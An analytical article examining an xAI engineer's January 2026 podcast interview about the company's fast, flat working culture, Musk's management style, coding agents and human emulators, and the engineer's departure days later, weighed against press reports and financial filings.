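# Sulaiman Ghori's Relentless interview about xAI and his departure days later

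## The interview, the engineer and the company

Sulaiman Khan Ghori is a software engineer who worked from March 2025 to January 2026 at xAI, the artificial intelligence company founded by Elon Musk that makes the chatbot Grok. On 15 January 2026, while Ghori still worked there, the podcaster Ti Morse published a long interview with him titled "WTF is happening at xAI". Ghori described how the company organised its work, how Musk ran it, how it had built its data centres so fast and what his team was developing. On 19 January, he announced on X that he had left.

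Press reports appeared from 20 January, and many linked the interview to his departure. Tech Politics' *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights* described widespread speculation that he had revealed confidential information, but added that neither he nor xAI had confirmed a reason for his leaving. Rude Vulture's *xAI Parts Ways With Developer After Discussing Human Simulations* gives the same date for his announcement. The show's own listing, Morse's *Relentless*, is the best authority on the interview, and it dates the episode 15 January and gives its length as 1 hour, 11 minutes and 39 seconds. Some outlets date it 16 January, which would shorten the gap before his farewell post from four days to three.

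### The show and its host

*Relentless* is an interview podcast about people who build companies. Apple's catalogue lists 90 episodes and shows Morse active from 2023. In an early version of the listing, Morse promised "timeless conversations with the world's greatest founders"; the tagline later became "Interviewing the greats". The guest before Ghori, a week earlier, was Shuo Wang, co-founder of the payroll company Deel, and the guest after him, two weeks later, was Mehul Nariyawala, co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker Matic. In the fifty episodes Morse published between September 2025 and August 2026, nearly all the guests are founders or chief executives, with a few investors, authors and officials. Ghori appears to be the only named guest interviewed as a staff engineer.

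Musk's methods are a regular subject. Morse has published two episodes titled "Why Elon Outcompetes Everyone". The first, in November 2025, was with Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that had put money into xAI. The second, in April 2026, was with Eric Jorgenson, who wrote *The Book of Elon*. An episode with the founder of a nuclear start-up includes a segment on how Musk creates urgency at his companies. The title of the Ghori interview resembles that of a September 2025 round table about a district of Los Angeles County, "WTF is happening in El Segundo". The description under the Ghori episode reads like a list of lessons for other founders, including how Musk deals with "fires", how xAI built a data centre in 122 days, and why one should challenge requirements.

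Ghori was speaking to a sympathetic host about his current employer. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* reports that he had been praising the company and looking for recruits for his team only days before he left. He therefore had an incentive to exaggerate xAI's speed, talent and ambition. He had much less incentive to invent details that embarrass the company, so these deserve somewhat more trust, although he could have exaggerated them too for the sake of a good story.

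The episode stayed online. A copy of the show's page from early September 2026, more than seven months after Ghori left xAI, still lists it with its original title and description.

### Ghori's place at xAI

Ghori joined xAI in March 2025 as a "member of technical staff", a title that AI companies give to engineers and researchers of very different seniority. He worked first on Ask Grok, a feature for asking the chatbot questions, and then on Macrohard, a project to automate office work done on computers. He left after about ten months, then changed his X profile to list Macrohard as a former post.

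Given those dates, Ghori could speak first-hand about Macrohard, which he worked on, and about how the company made decisions in 2025. But xAI built Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before he arrived, so he presumably learned what he said about the 122-day build from colleagues. When he spoke about the legal status of the sites, he used the present tense for the land leases, so he may have heard them discussed at work, but leases and permits were not his job.

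Press accounts have blurred several terms from the interview. A *human emulator* is xAI's name for an AI system that does computer work as a person does, by reading the screen and using the keyboard and mouse, so it needs no special connection to the software it uses. A *virtual employee* is a human emulator that xAI tested inside the company and listed on its organisation chart. Ghori said colleagues had sometimes messaged him to ask why one of these "employees" was not in that day. A *coding agent*, by contrast, is an AI system that writes and changes software under a person's direction. Ghori said one engineer with about twenty agents was rebuilding xAI's core production APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use its services.

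eWeek's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Testing 'Employees' That Aren't Human* told the story of the absent colleague and then said that some teams already relied heavily on "these agents", with the twenty-agent rebuild as the example. IBTimes UK also conflated the human emulators with the coding agents, and presented the confusion over the organisation chart as a side effect of the rebuild. A reader of either article would conclude that virtual employees were already doing a large share of xAI's engineering. Ghori's remarks support the narrower claim that coding agents were doing serious work on one project and that the company was testing human emulators on its own staff.

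Two more terms come from outside Macrohard. A *commit* is one recorded change to a shared body of software code, and Ghori put a dollar value on one. He used *temporary lease* to mean a short-term right to use the land under xAI's data centres. A lease differs from a building permit, which allows construction, and an air permit, which allows a site to emit pollutants. The Shelby County Health Department granted xAI an air permit in July 2025, but that permit does not determine who may occupy the land or for how long.

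### xAI in January 2026

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. By the time of the interview, its products were Grok, the image and video generator Grok Imagine, a voice agent, the online encyclopedia Grokipedia and X, which it had bought in March 2025, the month Ghori joined. That deal valued the AI business at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. On 6 January 2026, nine days before the episode came out, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority. It also reported about 600 million monthly users across X and the Grok apps, and computing capacity at Colossus I and II equal to more than a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI gave no valuation, but Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, gives a figure of $230 billion, about twice the combined value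 of the AI business and X ten months earlier. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out that xAI did not separate debt from equity, so it is unclear how much of the $20 billion was borrowed.

The workforce was small for such sums. Wikipedia's *xAI (company)* gives a figure of more than 1,200 employees for 2025, over 900 of them "AI tutors", hourly workers who helped to train Grok. (xAI laid off about 500 of the tutors that September.) On those numbers, only about 300 people did everything else, which makes it easier to believe that an engineer without a senior title could see a good deal of how the company worked.

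xAI's revenue was also small compared with its spending. Sacra estimates that the company ended 2025 with revenue running at roughly $500 million a year, excluding advertising on X. Fuller figures became public in May 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then xAI's owner, filed the prospectus required to sell shares to the public. The investor Tomasz Tunguz drew on it for the 2025 results of the AI segment, which combines xAI and X: $3.2 billion of revenue, $12.7 billion of capital spending, and an operating margin of minus 199 per cent, which implies an operating loss of about $6.4 billion. The segment spent about four dollars on buildings and equipment for each dollar of revenue, so the speed of construction, one of Ghori's main subjects, was close to the centre of the business.

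SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, two weeks after Ghori's farewell post. It paid entirely in stock, giving xAI's investors 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each share they held. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the terms valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Gerut (2026) noted in *Fortune*, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, that SpaceX was already preparing to sell shares to the public that year. In its May prospectus, the *S-1* (2026), SpaceX described the purchase as a way to join its rockets and satellites to xAI's AI development and to put computing capacity into orbit. The interview therefore came out between a very large funding round and the merger. Companies usually guard what their staff say in public at such times, so xAI might have minded the interview, but this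 is not evidence that xAI acted on it.

The company Ghori described soon changed. In March 2026 Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. By then, nine of the eleven co-founders besides Musk had left, according to Fortune (2026); Wikipedia puts the number at ten. On either count, most of the people who had ranked between Ghori and Musk had left within two months of the interview.

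### What there is to go on

The recording is the main source, and for much of what Ghori described it is the only one. No other xAI engineer has given a public account of the same months at comparable length. Public records are useful for checking some of his claims, chiefly those about land, permits, construction dates and money, but are of little use for a remark about how a meeting went. Later journalism helps there, since reporters have spoken to other people who worked at xAI. In The Information, Theo Wayt and Aaron Holmes thought the podcast especially notable because AI start-ups seldom tell messy stories about using their own products.

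Ghori's exact words are in the audio, which the usual podcast services carry; most of what circulates in writing is excerpt and paraphrase. Among the fullest notes are *Core Ideas*, which a GitHub user, liamzebedee (2026), posted two days after the episode, but they change some of his meaning. IBTimes UK quotes Ghori as saying of the API rebuild, "It's being done by one person with like 20 agents". The notes say that one person and twenty agents "can rebuild" such systems. Ghori was describing work in progress that he thought was going well, whereas the notes present it as a proven capability. The notes also refer to a "carnival permit" loophole in Memphis. In the passages IBTimes UK quotes, Ghori mentions a temporary lease and permits of the kind travelling carnivals use, but he does not use the word "loophole". The newspaper also added its own comment about cutting corners.

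*Insider Secrets of xAI*, a web page by lzwjava, is even further from the source. It gives a language model's answer to the question of what Ghori said, so it is no use as evidence of his words.

Direct quotations in the press are safer. eWeek and IBTimes UK give the anecdote about the missing virtual employee in almost identical wording. This is only limited evidence that the wording is accurate, because news sites often copy quotations from one another, and both articles may rest on one person's transcription. Quotations also lose the speaker's tone. When Ghori explained the carnival permits, Morse laughed and asked whether xAI was "actually just a carnival company", and Ghori answered that it was. They were joking, so the exchange is very little evidence of which permits xAI held, though in print Ghori's answer can look like a confession.

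There is less material on the departure. Ghori's post about it was two sentences long, friendly towards his former colleagues, and gave no reason for leaving. Business Insider put questions to everyone involved, according to the extracts in Briefly's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer*. Neither xAI nor Musk commented on the quotations or the departure, and Ghori did not reply.

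## What Ghori said about daily work at xAI

On his first day at xAI, Ghori got a laptop and a badge. Nobody gave him formal training or told him which team he was on. According to liamzebedee's notes, xAI also did without due dates and most written documents, among other things. Ghori presented these gaps as reasons for the company's speed.

### Three layers of staff

Ghori described an organisation with three layers. Engineers answered to co-founders and managers, who answered to Musk. He wanted few layers because each manager who passes information upward shortens it and loses detail, which he called compression.

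Engineers could also fix faults in another team's code and merge the fixes (add them to the shared code) straight away. Many software companies require the team that owns the code to approve such changes first, which is slower but catches mistakes by people who do not know that code well. Tech Politics reported that an engineer with a good idea could build it and show it the same day. In liamzebedee's version, people either called the idea dumb or asked why it wasn't done already. Engineers got responsibility by asking for it, and those who failed to deliver were supposed to leave.

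Few people wrote documentation because the work changed faster than they could describe it, though xAI was trying to get Grok to write it automatically. Everyone worked in one building, so engineers with questions walked over to a colleague's desk. That can work for a few hundred people, but a company with few written records loses more knowledge when someone leaves. Fortune reported that by March 2026, about a dozen senior engineers and most of the co-founders had left xAI.

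The flat structure also left managers with very large teams. Ghori said that xAI's managers still wrote code, but less than before, because some now had more than 100 people reporting to them. Giving each of 100 people half an hour a week would take a manager 50 hours. Most engineers must therefore have worked with little supervision or been supervised informally by other engineers. Ghori's story about the virtual employee suggests some informal supervision, since the colleagues who asked about it had seen on the organisation chart that it reported to him, although he was a staff engineer.

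### How he said the company saved time

xAI had no due dates, according to Ghori, because everything was due yesterday. The blog post *AS OF January, 2026* (2026), another listener's summary, agrees that deadlines did not really exist at the company. Engineers were to accept only physical or otherwise fundamental limits as real. If the obstacle was a habit or somebody's approval, they were to get rid of it.

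They treated time estimates the same way, going through the assumptions behind each one and trying to eliminate them. For example, an engineer might expect a task to take ten working days, including three spent waiting for computers and two waiting for another team's review. If the engineer can get the computers at once and skip the review, the task takes five days without anyone working faster. Ghori said that these audits at least doubled the speed of work.

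He made a similar claim about software. Modern programs run on many layers of other people's code, each of which adds a little delay. Ghori thought engineers could make anything built in the last ten years two to eight times better by stripping these layers away. The method was to remove a part first and put it back only if the system proved to need it. This is a good way to find waste when a failure shows up quickly and is easy to reverse, as with a slow screen in an app. It is riskier with parts that matter only occasionally, such as a backup system, because an engineer who removes one will probably see nothing go wrong for the first month.

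Ghori said new versions of xAI's models appeared daily, and sometimes several times a day. He presumably meant small models, or new versions trained on top of an existing one, because pretraining a big model takes weeks or months. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. Ghori favoured small models for Macrohard because his team could train and run them faster.

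Ghori's best-known advice was to try to finish a year-long project in a month. The attempt will probably fail, but the project may be done in two months, which is still six times faster than a year. Taking twice as long as planned looks like a failure, but Ghori's point was that the result should be compared with the original year instead of the plan.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a year being a fair estimate, and Ghori had just explained why such estimates are usually wrong. If a fair estimate was four months, finishing in two is only a twofold gain. The example also leaves out anyone who relied on the one-month date. A team that can start only when the first finishes will spend the second month waiting, unless its managers didn't believe the date.

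This speed may not have kept xAI level with its rivals. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed its purchase of the AI coding company Cursor in August 2026. Around that time, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report in The Information that relied on five anonymous insiders and is summarised in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). Ghori may still have been right about how his colleagues worked, since a fast company can fall behind if it chooses the wrong projects or loses its best people. But if xAI had really worked six times as fast as its rivals, it would be hard to explain why it trailed them. Ghori was comparing xAI with ordinary estimates, which its competitors may have been beating too.

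### The war room

Some of the speed came from long hours. Ghori described a "war room", where people work side by side on an urgent problem, that ran for more than four months. The group outgrew the room and moved into the gym. The office had sleeping pods and bunk beds for late nights, which eWeek also reported. Ghori spent ten months at xAI, so the war room lasted long enough to become the normal way of working.

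The long hours may also explain part of the sixfold gain. A team that works 80 hours a week instead of 40 will finish a year's work in six months even if its methods are no better. If Ghori's colleagues worked about that much during a two-month project, longer hours account for a factor of two and better methods for only a factor of three.

A job applicant gave separate evidence of late nights at xAI. In *Member of Technical Staff Interview Experience*, a first-hand report collected by the interview-coaching company Exponent, the applicant said xAI moved the final interview to a hackathon and held it in the office at one in the morning. The applicant had expected to work on a problem with the interviewer, but had to make sense of a large piece of unfamiliar code very quickly, and did not get the job. This is one anonymous account from someone with reason to be resentful, but it fits what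 Ghori described, and the applicant was not trying to recruit anybody.

Ghori spoke enthusiastically about these conditions, but a blogger writing in *AS OF January, 2026* thought such a place would exhilarate some people and exhaust others.

### Whom xAI wanted to hire

xAI hired "engineers, just engineers", in liamzebedee's summary, by which Ghori meant people who solve problems, whatever their background. Even the sales staff were engineers. Early in its life, he said, the company had fewer than eight people who were not. He can only have heard this from colleagues, since he joined two years after the founding, and it cannot describe the whole workforce of 2025, most of whom were tutors. It does suggest how small the product teams were. Three people built xAI's iPhone app, which served a very large number of users. Ghori added that xAI was the first place where he had to work hard to keep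 up with his colleagues.

Ghori looked for candidates who kept their code simple. An AI system will readily write 200 lines of code for a problem that needs ten, and the engineer has to recognize that ten are enough. Shorter code is easier to check and leaves less for the next person to understand, which is important in a company with little documentation.

Ghori also described an interview trap in which the interviewer gave the candidate a task with one deliberately wrong requirement and expected the candidate to object. Candidates who followed the instruction as given failed, however good their code. This makes sense at a company where engineers were supposed to question every assumption, but the trap probably selects for confidence as well as judgement. Most candidates assume that the interviewer sets the rules, and a capable one may notice the bad requirement but be too polite to mention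 it.

Published descriptions of xAI's interviews support Ghori's general picture but not the trap he described. Exponent lists the stages that xAI publishes for the software engineers it calls exceptional. Technical staff read a CV and a "statement of exceptional work", and candidates then have a 15-minute call, a practical coding test, a system design exercise and a presentation about a past project. A guide on the University of Miami's careers site (2026) adds that some interviewers give candidates a half-finished program and ask them to complete a missing function without a specification. These interviewers also extend the original problem step by step to see whether the first solution can absorb new demands. A missing requirement tests some of the same judgement as a wrong one, but the guide advises candidates to spend their time on unusual cases and on clean divisions between parts of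 the program, which will often take more than ten lines. Ghori may have been describing his own interviews rather than a company rule.

In March 2026, Musk apologised to talented people xAI had turned down, Fortune reported. He was rebuilding the company and needed to recruit, so the apology was partly meant to attract applicants. But he was also admitting that the hiring process Ghori praised had rejected people xAI would have wanted.

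### One engineer and twenty coding agents

As an example of how much one engineer could do, Ghori cited the API rebuild with about twenty coding agents. *Engineer at Elon Musk’s xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* quotes more of this passage than most reports do. Ghori said the agents were "very good" and the rebuild was "working well", but he didn't give a completion date or say how long a human team would have taken.

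The claim is easy to believe and has some independent support. According to the same article, the journalist Kylie Robison had reported earlier in January that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had cut off xAI's access. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told his team to expect "a hit on productivity" and urged them to try all kinds of other models. Wu was warning his own staff about a practical problem, not boasting to a podcast audience, so his message is good evidence that xAI's engineers depended on AI to write code. It also shows that some of them had been using a competitor's model, though it is not known which model ran the twenty agents.

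Ghori thought one person could do more now that AI handles the typing, but somebody still has to decide what to build and notice when 200 lines should be ten. If each of twenty agents proposed one change an hour, an engineer would have 160 changes to review in an eight-hour day, or three minutes for each. The engineer would have to either trust the agents a good deal or rely on automatic tests to catch their mistakes. Those mistakes would matter because these APIs carry live traffic from xAI's customers.

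Retellings have made the episode sound stranger than it was. In *What Does the Future Hold After “Human Emulators”*, Myers mistook the twenty coding agents for human emulators, much as eWeek and IBTimes UK had, and concluded that emulators can readily replace human workers.

### The $2.5 million commit

According to eWeek, Ghori said "We did the math" and valued engineers' work at "about $2.5 million per commit to the main repo", the company's main store of code. At that rate, an engineer who made five commits in a day would add $12.5 million, a figure liamzebedee also recorded.

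Neither eWeek nor liamzebedee recorded how the $2.5 million figure was calculated. Presumably, somebody divided a large amount of money by the number of commits. If so, dividing each possible starting amount by $2.5 million gives the number of commits it would require.

| Starting amount | Dollars | Commits needed at $2.5 million each |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's valuation in January 2026 | $230 billion | 92,000 |
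| Rise in the combined value of xAI and X since March 2025 | $117 billion | 46,800 |
| Revenue of xAI and X in 2025 | $3.2 billion | 1,280 |
| xAI's yearly revenue at the end of 2025, without advertising on X | $500 million | 200 |

Annual revenue cannot be the basis, because it would imply only 1,280 commits a year, which a few busy engineers could make. The valuation would imply 92,000 commits, or about 2,700 a month over xAI's 34 months. That is about nine a month for each of the roughly 300 staff who were not tutors, which is believable, although the company was smaller in its early days and some of the 300 did not write code. The rise in value since March 2025 would imply about sixteen a month each, which is also believable. The figure therefore probably came from the company's valuation in some form, or possibly from a revenue target for a later year.

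Whichever it was, the result is an average that divides the whole value of the company by its number of commits, but investors in xAI were also paying for data centres full of chips, the social network X, the cash they had just put in and Musk's reputation. When SpaceX bought xAI in February in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, the average for the same 92,000 commits would have risen from $2.5 million to $2.7 million with no change to the code.

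A single change is worth the difference between the company's value with it and without it, which the $2.5 million average does not measure. Correcting a spelling mistake adds almost nothing, a discovery that halves the cost of training a model could add far more than $2.5 million, and a change that takes the service down for a day reduces the company's value. If every commit added $2.5 million, and all 300 staff made five a day, as in the $12.5 million example, they would add $3.75 billion daily and double xAI's value in about two months.

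Another problem with counting commits is that they have no fixed size. An engineer can submit the same work as one commit or as ten. Under the delete-first method, someone who removes a part and restores it the next day has made two commits, notionally worth $5 million, and left the program unchanged. In July 2026, xAI published the code of its programming tool Grok Build as a single commit, in which the software developer Willison (2026) counted 844,530 lines. At Ghori's rate, the entire product would be worth $2.5 million, or about three dollars a line.

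Coding agents make the commit count even less meaningful. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes figures from Kyle Daigle, chief operating officer of GitHub, the largest site for storing code. GitHub users made 1 billion commits in 2025, and by April 2026 they were making 275 million a week. If xAI's commits multiplied by fourteen while its valuation stayed the same, the average value per commit would drop from $2.5 million to about $180,000, even though no individual change had become less useful. gu-log's *Cursor CEO* (2026), a blog post, relays an announcement by the head of Cursor that cloud agents there produced a million commits in two weeks. At $2.5 million each, those commits would be worth $2.5 trillion, about eleven times xAI's valuation.

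The number is therefore of little use as accounting, but it may have worked better as encouragement. Believing that each commit adds $2.5 million gives an engineer a reason to stay for one more before going to the bunk bed, and gives a listener who is considering a job at xAI a reason to apply.

### What Ghori was placed to see

Ghori worked at xAI for ten months, so he is a good source on how quickly colleagues on his own teams merged code, who had to approve an idea, and where people slept. His account is a weaker guide to the company as a whole, because engineers on other projects may have had stricter managers or gone home earlier, and the hundreds of tutors did a different job.

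*Engineer at Elon Musk's xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* notes that neither Musk nor xAI appears to have publicly disputed any of Ghori's details, though they don't usually keep quiet when they want to discredit someone. This lends some support to the embarrassing details, but much less to his claims about speed and talent, because a company has no reason to contradict an employee who calls his colleagues brilliant.

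Ghori was also still employed at xAI, and happy there. People who hated the war room had little reason to confide in him, and some would have left before he could meet them. Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI in the same period, has given a very different account. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Kim sued the company in California, alleging that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety in its work on Grok. Kim says that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders.

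These are allegations in a lawsuit and concern safety rather than working conditions in general. They don't necessarily contradict Ghori. An engineer with an idea for a new feature could build it in a day and let colleagues judge the result. Someone who thought a product should wait had nothing comparable to show, and a request to wait was probably the hardest kind to make at a company where everything was treated as overdue.

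## What Ghori said about Musk as a manager, and how other accounts compare

Ghori said that Musk ran xAI by going from "fire to fire", fixing whichever problem was most urgent. liamzebedee noted that Musk gave feedback on either broad strategy or fine technical detail, such as how quickly a program responds, and wanted disagreements settled by experiment instead of opinion. liamzebedee also noted that Musk revised his timelines daily as new information came in and asked at the end of meetings how he could help.

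Only one layer of managers separated Ghori from Musk, so he may have seen some of this himself. Colleagues could also have told him about it, and the notes don't show which parts he witnessed.

### Where Musk put his attention

Musk described himself in much the same way in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said he spends his time on the "limiting factor", meaning whatever is holding a company back most. Teams whose work is going well see little of him, and he had no regular meetings with his tunnelling business, The Boring Company. Where there is a problem, he holds engineering reviews once or twice a week and hears from the people who work under his managers. He forbids them to prepare, because otherwise they would flatter him. He remembers what each person said last time and judges whether the work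 is converging on a solution. His examples came mainly from SpaceX and Tesla, but if he held similar reviews at xAI, a staff engineer could easily have seen how he behaved.

Ghori described this attention as welcome, because an engineer could name an obstacle and Musk would remove it. Theo Wayt wrote in The Information in February 2026 that when Musk focuses on a problem, he usually fires people or makes them so miserable that they quit. Both descriptions may be right, since Musk could help an engineer who is waiting for chips and also fire the manager he blames for the delay. Employees would then have a good reason to report a supplier's mistake early but keep quiet about their own.

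Feedback that is either very broad or very detailed also leaves out the decisions in between, such as which of two features to finish first. A former employee told The Verge that xAI's leaders disagreed about which features to prioritize, and that infighting sometimes stalled progress (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). He added that xAI made many release decisions in a group chat on X that included Musk and all the staff. This fits Ghori's description of a company with very few layers, but it also suggests a drawback, since nobody below Musk may have had the authority to end an argument.

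The two men's accounts are harder to reconcile with what a second former employee told Field: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If experiments settled disagreements, an engineer with good data could prove Musk wrong. Perhaps that worked for technical questions, such as which of two programs responds faster, but an experiment can't show how permissive a chatbot ought to be. The second employee's example was about permissiveness. He said Musk was pushing to make the model "more unhinged" because Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

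### Timelines that changed every day

Ghori thought Musk's time estimates had become much more accurate with experience. This seems slightly inconsistent with Ghori's claim that xAI had no due dates, although an estimate that changes every day is not really a deadline.

Musk told Patel that he aims for the most aggressive date he thinks has a 50 per cent chance of being met, so he expects to be late half the time. This is a reasonable way to push a single team, but it works badly when a product needs several teams to finish together. If three teams each have an even chance of meeting the date, and their delays are unrelated, all three will meet it only one time in eight.

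At a meeting for all xAI staff in February 2026, Musk predicted that Grok's coding model would be state of the art in two to three months, or by about mid-May. He published the recording, and *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026) is a transcript of an edited version, with an admiring commentary at the end. On 22 April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff were writing code with rival tools such as Claude instead of Grok. In the August talk to Cursor's staff that Pearl described, Musk said that Grok desperately needed to catch up.

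Musk was still talking about catching up three months after this date had passed, so the forecast was wrong by a wide margin. Missing the date would prove little by itself, because he expects to miss half his deadlines.

### The Cybertruck

In Ghori's best-known story about Musk, xAI had new GPUs, the Nvidia chips it trains its models on. Musk told an engineer called Tyler "you can get a Cybertruck tonight" if Tyler could get a training run going on them within 24 hours. "We were training that night," Ghori said. "He got the Cybertruck." TeslaMagz, a website about Tesla, quotes the passage most fully, and eWeek has almost the same words.

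TeslaMagz adds that the new racks of chips in Memphis needed cabling, configuring and connecting to the rest of the cluster, which commonly takes days or weeks. It credits this estimate to unnamed engineers, and the quotations from Ghori don't include it. The added detail matters because the feat was much smaller if electricians had already cabled the racks when Musk made his offer.

The truck was a cheap incentive. TeslaMagz puts its value between the high five figures and the low six figures. If the new equipment contained 10,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour, leaving them idle for one day would waste $480,000, several times the price of the truck. The offer was also simple, since Tyler knew exactly what he had to do and would find out the same day whether he had won. Musk, who runs Tesla as well as xAI, could promise the prize without asking anybody.

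The weakness is that the prize rewarded starting a training run, which is much easier than keeping one going efficiently on a very large number of chips. At the February meeting, an engineer said that when xAI trained Grok 3, an earlier model, the company had just received 100,000 chips and thought its software was ready. But the software stopped working properly at around 30,000 chips, and the team had to rewrite almost half of it. According to *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, about seven people were working on the training system at the time. The chips have to work in lockstep, and any of them, or the switches and cables between them, can fail during a step of about five seconds.

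An engineer with 24 hours to win a truck would sensibly do whatever got the run started and leave such problems for later. Musk may have wanted that, since if a run starts tonight, the team can see tomorrow which parts are broken. But somebody then has to do the slower repairs, and Ghori mentioned no prize for those or for anyone else who worked that night, although his "we" suggests that Tyler had help.

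### The call to Nvidia

In the other story, xAI had a fault it could not fix alone. Musk called Nvidia, and a software patch arrived the next day. According to liamzebedee's notes, the call reduced weeks of back-and-forth to hours.

Normally, a customer reports a fault, a support engineer tries to reproduce it and asks for more information, and the report then waits until a developer is free. Writing the fix takes up little of the total time. A call from Musk to somebody senior removes most of the waiting, which illustrates Ghori's point that many delays come from habits and queues rather than physical limits.

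Few other managers could do the same. Nvidia had strong reasons to answer quickly because xAI was one of its largest customers and it had invested in xAI's January funding round. Even at xAI, the shortcut depended on Musk, who was also running several other companies. Engineers could use it only when a fault became serious enough to reach him, and those with less serious problems presumably waited in the normal queue. Engineers who came to rely on his calls would also have had less reason to build their own working relationships with Nvidia's engineers.

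### Planning backwards from revenue

Ghori also credited Musk with a method for planning years ahead. According to liamzebedee, it begins with a target for revenue or some other outcome. The planners choose one measure that drives the target, then work backwards to what the company will physically need. Many companies instead start with the equipment they expect to have and ask what they can sell with it.

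As an invented example, suppose xAI wanted $10 billion a year in revenue from human emulators and could charge $10,000 a year for each. It would need a million of them. If one chip could run ten emulators, it would need 100,000 chips, and if each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling, the site would need 150 megawatts. If a grid connection of that size took three years, the company would have to apply for it now, long before it had a product to sell. Asking the engineers what was slowing them down this week would not have revealed that the grid connection was the bottleneck.

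The method is useful for anything that takes a long time to build or buy, but the whole plan depends on the first number. If customers wanted only 100,000 emulators, nine tenths of the chips would go unused. A calculation that ends in physical requirements is also more likely to reveal a shortage of electricity than of experienced researchers or good training software.

xAI's results fit that pattern. The company acquired chips very quickly, but it seems to have used them poorly. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and that its "model flops utilization" had recently been about 11 per cent, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. This figure is the share of the chips' theoretical computing power that a developer actually gets out of them. A researcher at a rival firm said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get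 above 40 per cent, but called 11 per cent appallingly low.

At 11 per cent, 500,000 chips do as much work as 137,500 would at 40 per cent. Raising the figure from 11 to 22 per cent would have helped xAI as much as buying another 500,000 chips. The Information found the number especially surprising because xAI is known for setting up its chips the way Nvidia recommends. xAI could also telephone Nvidia, but that had evidently not solved the problem. Some of the waste was unavoidable, because researchers run the chips hard and then stop to study the results. The memo also covers only a few weeks, and Ghori may not have worked there at the time. Still, it is the best available evidence on whether Musk's methods produced results as well as activity, and it is unfavourable.

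### Fast work that didn't produce a lead

Nearly everyone who has talked about xAI agrees with Ghori that it moved fast. At the February meeting, a member of the image and video team said it updated the product several times a day and the model every other week. Another employee told possible recruits that xAI was "a grind" but that nobody had to write documents or deal with organisational overhead. Both spoke in front of Musk at what was partly a recruiting event, so their praise deserves the same caution as Ghori's.

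The critics are more persuasive on this point because they had no wish to flatter the company. The first former employee who spoke to Field said his colleagues were "iterating really fast". The second said that engineers sent their work straight to the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Senior engineers, including co-founders, exit xAI amid controversy* quotes a post from the week of the February departures that praised a team "shipping at a pace that shouldn't be possible".

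The accounts disagree about what the speed achieved. Field's first source said that xAI never moved far beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic had already released. The second complained that the company was copying what OpenAI had done a year earlier and took almost no risky bets. Ghori, though, described a place where people questioned every assumption. Engineers may have been bold in their methods even though the company was cautious in choosing what to build.

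Musk argued at the February meeting that only a company's velocity and acceleration matter, not its position at any moment. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him as concluding, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader." He also told the staff that no other company was close to xAI's pace.

The theory is correct if speed means progress, and it allows a fast company to be behind for a while. xAI would need 24 months to close the year's gap that Field's source complained about if it made a month and a half of progress for every month its rival made, so it could still have been behind in August 2026 without Musk being wrong. But frequent releases are a poor measure of progress, because a team can update a product every day and still be reproducing what a rival did last year.

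The pressure to catch up also seems to have driven people away. Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Jimmy Ba, one of the two, left after tensions within the technical team over demands for better models. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) says Ba had led research and safety, and also mentions reported tensions over the pace of product development. The same article says Musk was frustrated with xAI's "companions", chatbot characters that people had used less than the company hoped.

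The strain at xAI affected executives as well as engineers, and it began before the weeks around the SpaceX merger. In 2025 Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that the chief financial officer and the general counsel were among those who had recently left. It argued that conflicts at the top showed how Musk's unusual way of running companies was complicating his plans for xAI.

None of this shows that Ghori made up his description of Musk as a helpful manager. He worked on a project that Musk considered very important and, as far as is known, had not been blamed for a failure. A co-founder responsible for Grok's performance would have dealt with Musk in less pleasant circumstances.

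### Musk's explanations

Musk explained the departures as a normal part of growth. He told the February meeting that a few dozen people can simply talk to each other, but a company of several hundred needs more structure, much as an embryo develops organs and limbs. He said some people are better suited to the early stages of a company than to the later ones, and he thanked those who had left. He also wrote on X that xAI had had to part with some people to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

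TechCrunch's reporting gives this some support. It said some of the people who left wanted more autonomy and smaller teams, as employees who had enjoyed the early years and disliked what came next would. It also means Musk was moving away from the arrangement Ghori had praised less than a month earlier. Musk now thought xAI had outgrown the lack of structure that Ghori believed made it fast.

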